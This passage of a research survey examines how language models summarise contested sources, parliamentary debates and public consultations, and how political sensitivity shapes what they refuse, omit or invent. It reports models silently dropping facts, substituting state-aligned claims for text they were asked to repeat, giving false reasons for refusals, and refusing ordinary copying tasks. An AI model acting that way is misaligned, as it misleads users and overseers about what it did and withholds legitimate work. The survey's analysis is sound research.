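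For contested documents, it would be better to keep the extraction step and replace the merging step with a record of who claims what. *MODS* (2025) describes a similar system, which treats each document as a speaker, questions the relevant speakers on each topic, and outlines their positions and facts before writing a summary.

### Rival histories on Wikipedia

Sometimes a source text already presents a consensus where other sources disagree. Creanga and colleagues studied how Wikipedia's Romanian, Hungarian, Russian, Turkish and English editions cover three events that Romania and its neighbours remember differently. For the Battle of Posada, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330, they collected 119 citations from three editions, and only two of the cited sources appeared in more than one edition. In the Romanian article, 91% of citations supported the Romanian version of events.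 The Hungarian article was more balanced, with 23% supporting the Romanian version and 25% the Hungarian one.

A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, classified the citations, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators. A faithful summary of the Romanian article alone would be one-sided too. The editions also change over time. In 29 versions of the articles on the other two events, from 2005 to 2024, the Russian edition hardly mentioned Soviet deportations from Bessarabia until 2024.

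Creanga and colleagues then tested whether a model could summarise rival accounts fairly. They used one event, the Night Attack of 1462, in which Vlad the Impaler raided an Ottoman camp. A model extracted claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles and matched those that conflicted, such as that the attack was a victory and that it was a failed assassination. It then wrote a summary using one of four prompts, and an LLM judge scored the results from 0 to 1:

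| Prompt | Neutrality | Conflict preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: summarise these sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Mediator: write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Academic: write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial: preserve the conflict, state what each source says and do not resolve the dispute | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the standard prompt, the model often chose one side's version, for instance on whether the attack succeeded. The judge also scored source attribution. Creanga and colleagues credit the adversarial prompt's success to its high score on this measure, because the prompt made the model name the source of each disputed claim.

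The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Creanga and colleagues define a neutral summary as one that describes the conflict and attributes each claim without endorsing either side, which is almost exactly the instruction in the adversarial prompt. But the academic prompt did nearly as well without mentioning disagreement. Earlier steps had also found and paired the conflicts, which the agents in the due-diligence test did badly.

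Prompts helped much less in a test by Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, who asked three models for short reports based on 100 sets of conflicting web pages. They measured the share of claims in each report that some pages supported and others contradicted. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share was 51.3% with a plain prompt and 50.2% with detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed instructions raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%.

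But this measure may penalise good reports. The software may split a sentence such as "A reports X, while B reports Y" into two claims and count both as one-sided. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the weak results. The Google test is probably a better guide, because it graded whole answers on 115 questions with conflicting opinions or findings. In that test, the share of neutral answers doubled when the model identified the type of conflict before answering.

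### When both sides have the same evidence

Models can treat two parties evenly when nothing distinguishes them, but a job title may be enough to make them favor one. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (Lee, August 2026) tested six models on a dispute between two people who had the same eye injury and blamed each other for it. All six treated the parties equally in all 200 runs.

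Lee then described one person as a surgeon and the other as a painter. GPT-5.6 Terra and Llama 3.3 70B still never took sides, and Claude Sonnet 5 took sides in only three runs. But Gemini 3.5 Flash blamed the painter in 146 of 200 runs, Qwen3 in 171 and Grok 4.5 in 193. Across all the models, 512 of the 523 one-sided answers blamed the painter.

The models' reasoning was that a swinging brush could easily injure an eye and that a surgeon has steady hands, so this may not be simple deference to status. They were also assigning blame rather than summarising, so the rates don't apply to summaries. The experiment is still relevant because the parties in a political file nearly always have titles, and a model could use those titles to decide whose account to believe without telling the reader.

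### The risk of false balance

If a model preserves every dispute, anyone can get a baseless claim into a summary just by making it. A model told not to resolve disputes would give the allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election the same weight as the official reviews that upheld the result. Journalists call this false balance, and it can mislead readers as badly as hiding a real disagreement.

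Creanga and colleagues reply by separating disputes of interpretation from disputes of fact. Whether a war was justified is a matter of interpretation, so a summary can set out each side's view and stop there. The number of people who died is a matter of fact, so a summary should report that the sources disagree and also say what the evidence supports, because their figures may not be equally credible. Creanga and colleagues call for rigorous fact-checking to guard against false balance, but their own system doesn't include any.

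This is a good reply where there is evidence to check. In the invented committee report, whether the pilot cut evictions by 30 or 10 per cent is a question of fact, but the ministry has withheld the eviction records. A summary can only give both figures with their sources and mention that the records were withheld. Other disputes mix fact and interpretation. Whether the Night Attack was a victory depends partly on how many soldiers died and partly on what Vlad was trying to achieve.

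Looking for conflicts can make a model's answers worse on questions where the sources agree, but the effect seems fairly small. When Cattan and colleagues had Gemini identify the type of conflict before answering, its share of appropriate answers to such questions fell from 78% to 75%, or to 71% when it did both in a single step. The usual mistake on these questions was to express doubt or offer alternatives when the answer was clear.

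Sceptical users don't seem to push models towards false balance on science. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), none of three models retreated from the scientific consensus when a user expressed doubt about it, and a Llama model asserted the consensus about three times as strongly.

Telling a model where its sources conflict can make its answers more accurate. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They showed each model where its retrieved documents disagreed and asked it to answer again. On the 221 questions where its documents conflicted, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

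One of the answers that got worse in these tests was about whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. According to the answer key, only importing and selling gum are illegal. A model first answered correctly, but changed its answer based on several documents that described chewing itself as illegal. The method gives every document equal weight, whether it comes from an official body or a conspiracy website. Having a model rate the documents' trustworthiness first raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

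## Are all speakers and minority views represented equally?

Summaries of debates and consultations leave out some people more often than others. Who gets left out can depend on when they spoke, which language they used, which party they belong to, or how unusual their opinion is. Researchers call this inclusion bias. A single summary rarely reveals it, because every summary has to leave something out. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) therefore distinguish the fairness of one summary from fairness across a large set in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*.

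Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, looked for such patterns in summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. Five models summarised each debate in English: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3. Each model used four methods on both the original multilingual transcript and the official English translation, producing 2,000 summaries.

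### A debate about doughnuts

Many automatic scores compare a summary with the whole source. One of them, BERTScore, matches each word or part of a word in one text with the closest in meaning in the other. To show why this works poorly for debates, Cunningham and colleagues wrote a short one about office spending. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks this would waste money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. They then scored four summaries in two ways:

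| Summary | Compared with the whole debate | Average over the three speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

When each summary was compared with the whole debate, the fair paraphrase scored worst, even below the summary in which John opposes his own doughnuts.

The scores in the last column come from their own method, which checks one speaker at a time:

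1. A language model, Qwen3, reads only the summary and rebuilds the speaker's contribution from whatever the summary attributes to that person.
2. BERTScore compares this reconstruction with the actual speech. If the summary doesn't mention the speaker, there is nothing to rebuild and the score is 0.
3. The average over all speeches is the score for the summary.

The rebuilding step seems reliable. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers, and 96% of their verdicts were favourable. Scores also changed little when other models did the rebuilding.

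The comparison with the speech is weaker. The fair paraphrase scores only 0.05 more than the summary without Ringo. Leaving him out removes one speaker's score from the average, since (0.77 + 0.77 + 0) / 3 = 0.51. In the swapped summary, if Ringo still scores 0.77, John and Paul must average about 0.37, although the summary gives the opposite of what each of them said. A middling average could therefore reflect omissions, reversed positions or harmless rewording. Small differences between groups of speakers are hard to interpret, but a score near zero clearly means that the summary left someone out.

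### Speaking order

When the models summarised a whole transcript in one step, the Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the last speakers and ignored many in the middle. Language models are known to use long inputs unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues call GPT-5 an exception, but their regression shows a small, statistically significant disadvantage for later speakers in its summaries too.

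An instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not reduce the effect in any model. It also made GPT-5 represent speakers worse overall. The regression implies that GPT-5's score for a speaker in the middle of a debate fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

A step-by-step method worked better:

1. The model summarises each speech separately under fixed headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals.
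2. It writes one summary of all the issues, another of all the positions, and so on.
3. It combines these into a summary of the debate.

The regression implies these average scores for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate:

| Model | One step: start | Middle | End | Step by step: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
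| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The step-by-step method made the scores more even, but partly by representing the favoured speakers less well. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the first speakers' scores fell by more than the middle speakers' scores rose.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried summarising each speech separately and going straight from those summaries to the final one. This helped GPT-5 but did not significantly change the order effect in the Claude models. In Phi-4 it strengthened the bias towards the end, where the implied score rose from 0.19 to 0.55 while the middle stayed at 0.08.

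Some of the order effect may reflect reasonable editing. In the European Parliament, the member responsible for a report usually opens the debate and the party groups' official speakers follow, so early speeches often matter more. But the importance of early speeches can't explain why different models favoured opposite ends of the same debates.

### Language and party

Speakers of languages with less online text, which the study estimated from the number of Wikipedia articles, received lower scores. This effect was smaller than the effect of speaking order, and the step-by-step method mostly didn't help. The disadvantage remained even when the models worked from the official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that these translations had lost information, because the Parliament often translates through a third language.

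The measure may be another cause. The reconstructions are in English, but BERTScore compares them with the speeches in their original languages. A Hungarian speaker's score therefore depends on how well the software matches English with Hungarian, while an English speaker's does not. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such software has limits and that they had few speeches in the rarer languages. The study is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves treat these speakers worse.

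After adjusting for speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues also found that the Claude models represented speeches from left-of-centre groups more fully than those from other groups. Phi-4 showed the same tendency, but only once step-by-step summarising had reduced the number of speakers it left out. One-step summaries from the two small models were too poor to show any difference between parties.

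The score was split into recall and precision to find out whether the other parties suffered from omission or misrepresentation. Recall measures how much of a speech appears in the reconstruction, and precision measures how much of the reconstruction the speech supports. The left-of-centre groups' advantage was mainly in recall, so the bias came mostly from what the models left out rather than what they invented.

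The study gives a speaker whom the summary omits a precision of 1, because the summary attributes nothing false to that person. A party whose speakers are often omitted will therefore appear to be quoted accurately. The result is good evidence that the other parties got less space, but weaker evidence that the models described those parties correctly when they included them. The party comparison also doesn't adjust for language or speech length, either of which could account for some of the gap.

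The debates are about 20 years old because the Parliament stopped translating its transcripts after that term. Its parties and the subjects it debates have changed since then, so the party effect in particular may not hold in current debates.

The study has no human-written summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether a parliamentary clerk would be fairer. In a test on Amazon and Yelp reviews, *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) found that human-written summaries were less balanced than those from GPT-3.5. Larger models don't reliably solve the problem. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested political balance in summaries of several news articles and found that mid-sized models often did better than the smallest and the largest.

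### Arguments for and against

A summary could mention every speaker and still make a contested proposal look popular. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to detect this. A language model links each argument in a debate to the numbered provisions of the proposal and labels it as support or attack. It then does the same for the arguments in the summary.

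Each provision gets a strength between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means an even balance. If *n* arguments support it directly and *m* attack it, and nobody answers any of them, the formula reduces to:

strength = 0.5 + ½(*S* − *A*), where *S* = 1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup> and *A* = 1 − 0.8<sup>*m*</sup>

Two supporting arguments and one objection give a strength of 0.58. If a summary drops the objection, the strength rises to 0.68.

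They scored summaries of two debates by Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku:

| Measure | Debate 1: Sonnet | Debate 1: Haiku | Debate 2: Sonnet | Debate 2: Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore against the whole debate | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Provisions that stay on the same side of 0.5 | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Provisions whose strength changes by no more than 0.1 | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |
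| Average share of arguments in favour (53% and 50% in the debates) | 52% | 58% | 52% | 65% |

Sonnet and Haiku have nearly the same BERTScores, but the other measures show that Haiku's summaries left out more of the opposing arguments. One provision in the second debate called for the EU's Better Regulation programme to continue. The provision's strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Haiku kept only one argument against it, while Sonnet kept six.

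The figures in the second row probably make the summaries look worse than they were. Many provisions had a strength close to 0.5 in the debate, so a tiny change could move them across 0.5 and count as a failure, as Sonnet's change from 0.47 to 0.54 did.

The formula also penalises short summaries. Suppose a debate contains 40 direct arguments for a provision and 20 against. Both *S* and *A* are close to 1, and the strength is 0.51. A summary that keeps four supporting arguments and two objections has the same two-to-one ratio, but its strength is 0.62, which differs from the debate's by more than the permitted 0.1. The average share of arguments in favour avoids this problem. By that measure, Sonnet kept the overall balance in both debates, while Haiku favoured supporting arguments, especially in the second.

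All these measures depend on a model labelling the arguments correctly, which is hard even for people. Two experts agreed on about 77% of argument pairs, and Claude Haiku, which did the labelling, was right on 68%. It counted a sentence about investing in education, research and flexible markets as support for the Better Regulation provision. The method is a promising way to find missing objections, but only two debates have been scored, so it is not yet a reliable measure of how often objections are missing.

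### Minority opinions in public consultations

Consultations can produce thousands of comments from people who speak only for themselves. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025), Zhu and colleagues tested how well summaries represent such people. For each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping and refugee policy, 300 Americans wrote an opinion. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

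Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, read a summary of other people's opinions and rated from 1 to 5 how far it reflected their own perspective. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether policymakers should use it.

Zhu and colleagues used the ratings to train a small judge model that predicts how someone with a given opinion would rate a summary. This let them score 18 models on far more summaries than people could read.

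To study minority opinions, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether Donald Trump's tariffs would do more good or harm, and how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minority opinions in two ways. They asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's in the US, and they used software to pick out roughly the 10% of opinions least like others on the same side or topic.

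On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented minority opinions less well by these amounts:

| How the study identified minorities | Tariffs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own answers | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software | About 0.03 | About 0.04 |

One point on the raters' five-point scale corresponds to 0.125 here, so the gaps range from about a sixth to two-thirds of a point. Randomly chosen groups of the same size as the minorities the software identified differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002. Across all ten original questions, the average gap for these minorities was 0.036, and it was similar for all 18 models.

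The pattern is consistent, but it comes from the judge model's scores, not from the participants' own ratings. The model's scores for how well a summary represented someone correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.47), and more weakly on two new topics (0.20). The model may also give low scores when someone's opinion is unusual or hesitant, even if the summary covers it. Comparing random groups can't rule this out, because the opinions in those groups aren't unusually worded.

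The two methods found mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. One person who identified their own opinion as a minority view thought that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and more data was needed, but many others thought the same. The software picked out someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. Neither method directly tests what happens to a sizeable political minority, such as the 30% who oppose a popular policy.

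*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the order of comments affects summaries. But the study's test of two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments found no consistent effect. One likely reason this differs from the parliamentary results is that short comments often repeat one another, so a model can ignore one without losing its point. A summary can also represent an opinion without naming anyone.

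*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least seven US federal agencies already use AI to help analyse public comments. The UK government's tool, Consult, suggests themes for officials to approve, then assigns each response to one or more of them. The government plans to roll it out fully in 2027, according to *Consult* (2026).

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a test of Consult by the team that built it, using a consultation on disability benefits. Reviewers checked the themes Consult assigned to 70,738 answers. They added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so Consult missed points more often than it found points that weren't there. About 4.5% of answers, or roughly 3,200, made a point that none of the approved themes covered. The rate was almost the same for people with and without a disability.

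Incubator for AI concludes that the list of themes missed nothing common. This is probably right if the 3,200 answers made many different points, but the percentage alone can't show whether hundreds of people shared one concern. The team also compared how Consult and the reviewers ranked the themes, but left out any theme found in fewer than 5% of answers to a question. Some UK consultations receive more than 100,000 responses, so a theme below this threshold could represent almost 5,000 people.

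### When leaving out a view misleads

A summary of 1,000 opinions about AI can leave out the amusing detail about kombucha without misleading anyone, because readers would still draw the same conclusions about how AI has changed people's lives. Other omissions change the meaning of the rest of the summary. For example, leaving out Ms Oren's dissent makes the invented committee sound unanimous.

Choosing the most popular points can shut out a large minority. In an example from *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), 60 people approve of one set of ten items and 40 approve of another. If a system picks the ten items with the most support, all ten come from the larger group's set. A proportional choice would include six items from the larger group's set and four from the smaller group's.

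Researchers have proposed several rules to prevent unequal representation in summaries. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) borrows one from US employment practice, under which no group's selection rate should be less than 80% of the highest rate for any group. If a summary includes 10% of the government side's statements, it should include at least 8% of the opposition's.

*Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) adapts a rule from voting theory called justified representation. If *n* people take part and the result can include *k* points of view, any group of at least *n*/*k* people who share a position should have at least one member whose views the result represents. For 1,000 commenters and a ten-point summary, the threshold is 100 people. This is a sensible minimum, because a summary needs a good reason to leave out a position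 shared by a tenth of participants.

Counting comments isn't enough to decide which views a summary should include. Campaign letters can inflate the count, as in the SNAP study, and an organiser can always generate more. A point raised in only one comment may also be the most important in the file. US courts require agencies to respond to significant comments, and Spangher and colleagues found that about 30% of commenters brought specialised knowledge. If one lawyer points out that a rule conflicts with an existing statute, a summary for the agency should include that point even if thousands of others wrote about something else.

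Fairness also depends on the summary's purpose. In a consultation, a summary can usually merge comments from 50 people who make the same argument. In a parliament, voters may want to know what their own representative said, even if someone else made the same point. The IPU, the international association of national parliaments, lists correct speaker identification and proportional coverage among its goals for AI summaries of parliamentary sessions. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) found that people can tell fair summaries from unfair ones, but that their reasons depend on the context.

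A summary can treat the two main sides equally and still mislead by omitting a minority view. In the doughnut debate, John wants more doughnuts, Paul calls them a waste of money, and only Ringo suggests pastries. A summary that reports only John's and Paul's views gives one argument for and one against, but the office manager will think the choice is between doughnuts and nothing.

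## Does political content change what models invent or leave out?

Models hallucinate most on heavily contested political topics, and some refuse or distort material that a government finds sensitive. The evidence that their inventions favour one political side is much weaker.

Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, looked for a political direction in hallucinations. They used 21,727 US political news articles from 2012 to 2022, which expert annotators had labelled as left (10,261), centre (4,252) or right (7,214). The test had four steps:

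1. Llama 3 8B read each article and wrote one neutral question about its main point.
2. Four small models, including Llama 3 8B itself, answered the question from the article.
3. A hallucination detector, ANAH-v2, compared each sentence of the answer with the article. Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as hallucinated if the article contradicted it or didn't support it.
4. A classifier labelled each hallucinated sentence as left-leaning or right-leaning. This step left out the centre articles.

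| Model | Sentences hallucinated | Hallucinated sentences labelled left | The same, for right-leaning articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 21.3% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.2% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 7.8% | 66.9% | 61.9% |
| All four | about 15% | 67.5% | 63.2% |

Hallucinations were most common on presidential politics, elections, healthcare, immigration and gun control. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen a lot of conflicting information about these topics. All of the articles were political news, so the study can't show whether models hallucinate more on politics than on other subjects, such as sport. An article's political leaning made little difference. DeepSeek hallucinated in 22.5% of sentences about left-leaning articles and 20.7% about right-leaning ones, and GPT-4o-Mini's rates were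 almost identical.

The prompt may have raised all these rates. It told the models that they "MUST provide a factual answer" and that they should give only the answer, which left them no obvious way to indicate that the article didn't settle the question.

The detector is also only about 90% accurate, and nobody had validated it specifically on political news. If it wrongly flagged 5% of supported sentences, those false alarms would make up more than half of GPT-4o-Mini's apparent hallucinations.

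### Do the inventions really lean left?

Wang and colleagues conclude that hallucinations "systematically inject left-leaning content" whatever the model is reading. That conclusion depends entirely on their classifier, which they trained on the headlines and opening text of whole articles. On articles it had not seen, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, was 0.74 out of 1. It correctly labelled 77% of left-leaning articles and 70% of right-leaning ones.

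A single sentence gives the classifier much less evidence than a whole article. "The Senate will vote on the bill on Thursday" has no political leaning, but the classifier must still label it left or right. If it tends to label neutral sentences "left", the results will show a leftward drift where none exists. Suppose half of the hallucinated sentences are neutral and the classifier labels 80% of those left. Suppose the other half are evenly split between left and right, and it labels 53% of them left, as it did with whole articles. It would then label about 67% of all the hallucinated sentences left, almost exactly what the study found.

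The study's classifier may have had trouble with single sentences. The published rates imply that it labelled about 70% of hallucinations from left-leaning articles as left, compared with 63% of those from right-leaning articles. The gap was far wider for whole articles, where it labelled 77% of left-leaning and 30% of right-leaning ones as left. Either the models invented similar content whichever side's articles they were given, or the classifier could hardly tell the sentences apart and often labelled them left by default.

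Running the classifier on the supported sentences in the same answers would largely settle the question. If it also labelled about two-thirds of those as left, the result would not be specific to hallucination, but if it labelled about half of them left, the case for drift would be much stronger. The four models wrote nearly 100,000 supported sentences, but the paper doesn't report what share of them the classifier labelled left. Its only control is a test on unseen whole articles, 53.4% of which the classifier labelled left. That test doesn't show how the classifier treats single sentences written by a language model.

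Wang and colleagues argue that random classifier errors would hide a drift rather than create one. This is true of errors that affect both sides equally, but a tendency to label neutral sentences "left" isn't random. They also point out that four independently developed models showed the same pattern, but the same classifier produced all four results, and the models all answered the same questions. If Llama's questions were slanted, they could have pushed every model in the same direction, and the fact that Llama showed the weakest drift is only weak evidence against this.

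The drift may still be real, since other researchers have found left-leaning tendencies in model output, and in the parliamentary debates described earlier, the Claude models covered left-of-centre groups more fully. But this study doesn't establish the drift even for the models it tested, none of which is close to the leading models of 2026.

### Uncertainty about the next word

The study's evidence on when models hallucinate is stronger. It rests on entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's probabilities for the next token are:

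*H*(*p*) = −Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, and the sum covers the model's whole vocabulary. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if one token has a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy over the tokens in each sentence.

For the three models whose full probabilities were available, mean entropy was 0.639 for hallucinated sentences and 0.323 for supported ones. These values are roughly equivalent to choosing among 1.9 and 1.4 equally likely tokens, respectively.

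They then predicted hallucination from a sentence's entropy and length. The prediction had an AUC of 0.78, meaning that a randomly chosen hallucinated sentence gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen supported one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also report that each additional unit of entropy multiplied the odds of hallucination by 40, but one unit is about three times the gap between the two averages. A difference equal to that gap multiplies the odds by about 3.2.

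Entropy seems a reasonable warning sign for guesses, but it also rises when a model has learned a fact and could word it in several ways. It can also miss errors. One invented figure may barely affect the average entropy of an otherwise predictable sentence, and a model that drops an attribution may have low entropy at every word.

The link between uncertainty and political direction varied by model. Hallucinated sentences with higher entropy were labelled "left" more often for DeepSeek and Llama, but not for Mistral. Wang and colleagues could not get a useful result for GPT-4o-Mini because it provides probabilities for only its five most likely tokens.

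### Refusal and silent omission

Users who get a refusal know that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a fluent answer that leaves out the same information gives them no such warning. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) call refusals hard censorship and omissions soft censorship, without assuming that either is intentional.

Researchers asked 14 models to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, using whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations each model supported. The models refused in only 3.3% of their 156,486 answers, but some refused far more often about people from their own country. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most about Chinese figures, and two Russian models refused most about Russian ones. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most about people from the United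 States and other developed countries.

Omission is harder to measure because someone has to decide what the answer should have included. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80% of models mentioned, such as that a person had been accused of a particular crime. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures, but its answers often contained omissions by this measure.

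That contrast is a good reason not to rely on refusal rates alone, but it is based on very few people. In the analysis of crimes in English answers, the models reached the 80% threshold for only 9 of 57 figures born in China. The models with the highest omission rates, which included Claude, also wrote shorter answers, and the study didn't adjust for length. Most of the models were Western, so an omission could just mean that a model departed from a Western consensus. The method also can't detect anything that most models leave out.

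The reasoning text that some models produce before answering gives more direct evidence, because it can show that a model had the information. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that the Chinese authorities had censored. The system blocked the request or returned a blank for 12 topics (1.9%). Silent omission was six times as common as these refusals. For another 72 topics (11.1%), the model's reasoning contained key terms from the question but its answer contained none.

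Counting key terms is a crude measure, since an answer can discuss a protest without using the words in the question. Qiu and colleagues found no such cases among 20 topics unrelated to China, but 20 is too few for a firm comparison. Even if omission were just as common among such topics, a sample of 20 would contain no cases about one time in ten.

Filters on DeepSeek's website can't fully explain such behaviour. *R1dacted* (2025) tested copies of R1 running on the researchers' own machines. On some questions about China, the model skipped its reasoning and either refused or gave a standard positive answer.

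### Inaccurate answers about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Among the Chinese models, when asked in Chinese, Baichuan's refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when refusals were excluded.

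Some answers were completely inaccurate, meaning that they failed to convey the main facts. This happened in about 22% of DeepSeek's answers, compared with 6–10% for the American models. The rate for Baichuan's model and ChatGLM was about 8%, so they were no worse than the American models in this respect. Pan and Xu describe three patterns:

- Refutation: the model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as such.
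- Avoidance: the model leaves out the main point. Asked about internet censorship, one described how the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites.
- Fabrication: the model invents something else. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

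The description of Liu could result from censorship, or it could be an ordinary hallucination by a model that had learned little about him. These explanations overlap because censorship also removes information from the Chinese text used in training.

Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu think these rules are an important cause of the refusals, partly because the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. They caution that their study can't prove this. The models they tested date from 2023 and early 2025.

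### When the user supplies the text

Most of this research tests what models know, so it doesn't show what they would do with a document. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They gave models the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and asked them to repeat it.

Overall refusal rates were low, at 1.2% for GPT-5, about 2.6% for DeepSeek and 3.9% for GPT-4.1. But DeepSeek refused 30.9% of pages on topics that are sensitive in China, even though it was given the text. GPT-4.1 refused 4.9% of these pages and GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

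DeepSeek also sometimes replaced the text it was asked to repeat. Given a passage about Taiwan, it instead wrote that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". In a grounded task, this would be both an omission and a hallucination. Dai and colleagues' refusal rates exclude such substitutions, as well as answers that cut the text short or removed parts of it, so they understate how often models failed to repeat the text.

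The American models also refused some requests on sensitive topics. GPT-5 refused to repeat a page on the Weinstein effect, the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against powerful men, because the page might be defamatory. It offered a "neutral overview" instead. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% over two weeks in August 2025, though OpenAI had announced no new policy. Each topic had only about ten pages, so the increase represents about four pages.

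The reasons models gave for refusing were unreliable. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, giving its length as the reason, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Repeating a whole page is an unusual request, and a model that refuses to copy text might still summarise it well.

### From refusing to reframing

When models refuse less often, users don't necessarily get a more accurate account. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine small models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. Most of the requests were to describe a photograph, such as one of a protest in Hong Kong. An LLM judged whether each answer promoted the Chinese government's account over the documented record, for example by calling a detention facility a "vocational skills education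 and training center".

The results for four successive versions of Qwen were as follows. The last column leaves out refusals:

| Model | Refusals | Answers that advanced the official account | Median length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Refusal rates alone would make the newer models look more open. Longer answers have more room for a slanted phrase, which may explain part of the rise. But length can't explain the increase from 21.4% to 33.0% between the last two versions, because answers became slightly shorter. The versions also differ in size and design, so the cause is unclear.

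The judge probably missed many cases. When three human experts reviewed 200 answers, their majority view agreed with 86% of the judge's flags, but the judge found only 44% of the answers the experts flagged. If those rates hold for all 21,708 answers, the true overall rate is about 21%, twice the reported 10.9%. But the experts often disagreed about what counted as advancing the official account.

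The language of the request affected the rate for every model. The rate was 16.0% for requests in Chinese and 5.9% for those in English. For the two non-Chinese models, it was 6.4% in Chinese and 1.6% in English. In the *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

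In one part of Yang and colleagues' test, the models received no image and had to introduce a named person or subject. They refused 25.0% of these requests, and 36.5% of the answers advanced the official account. This task is closer to ordinary chatbot use, but the models still had no document to follow.

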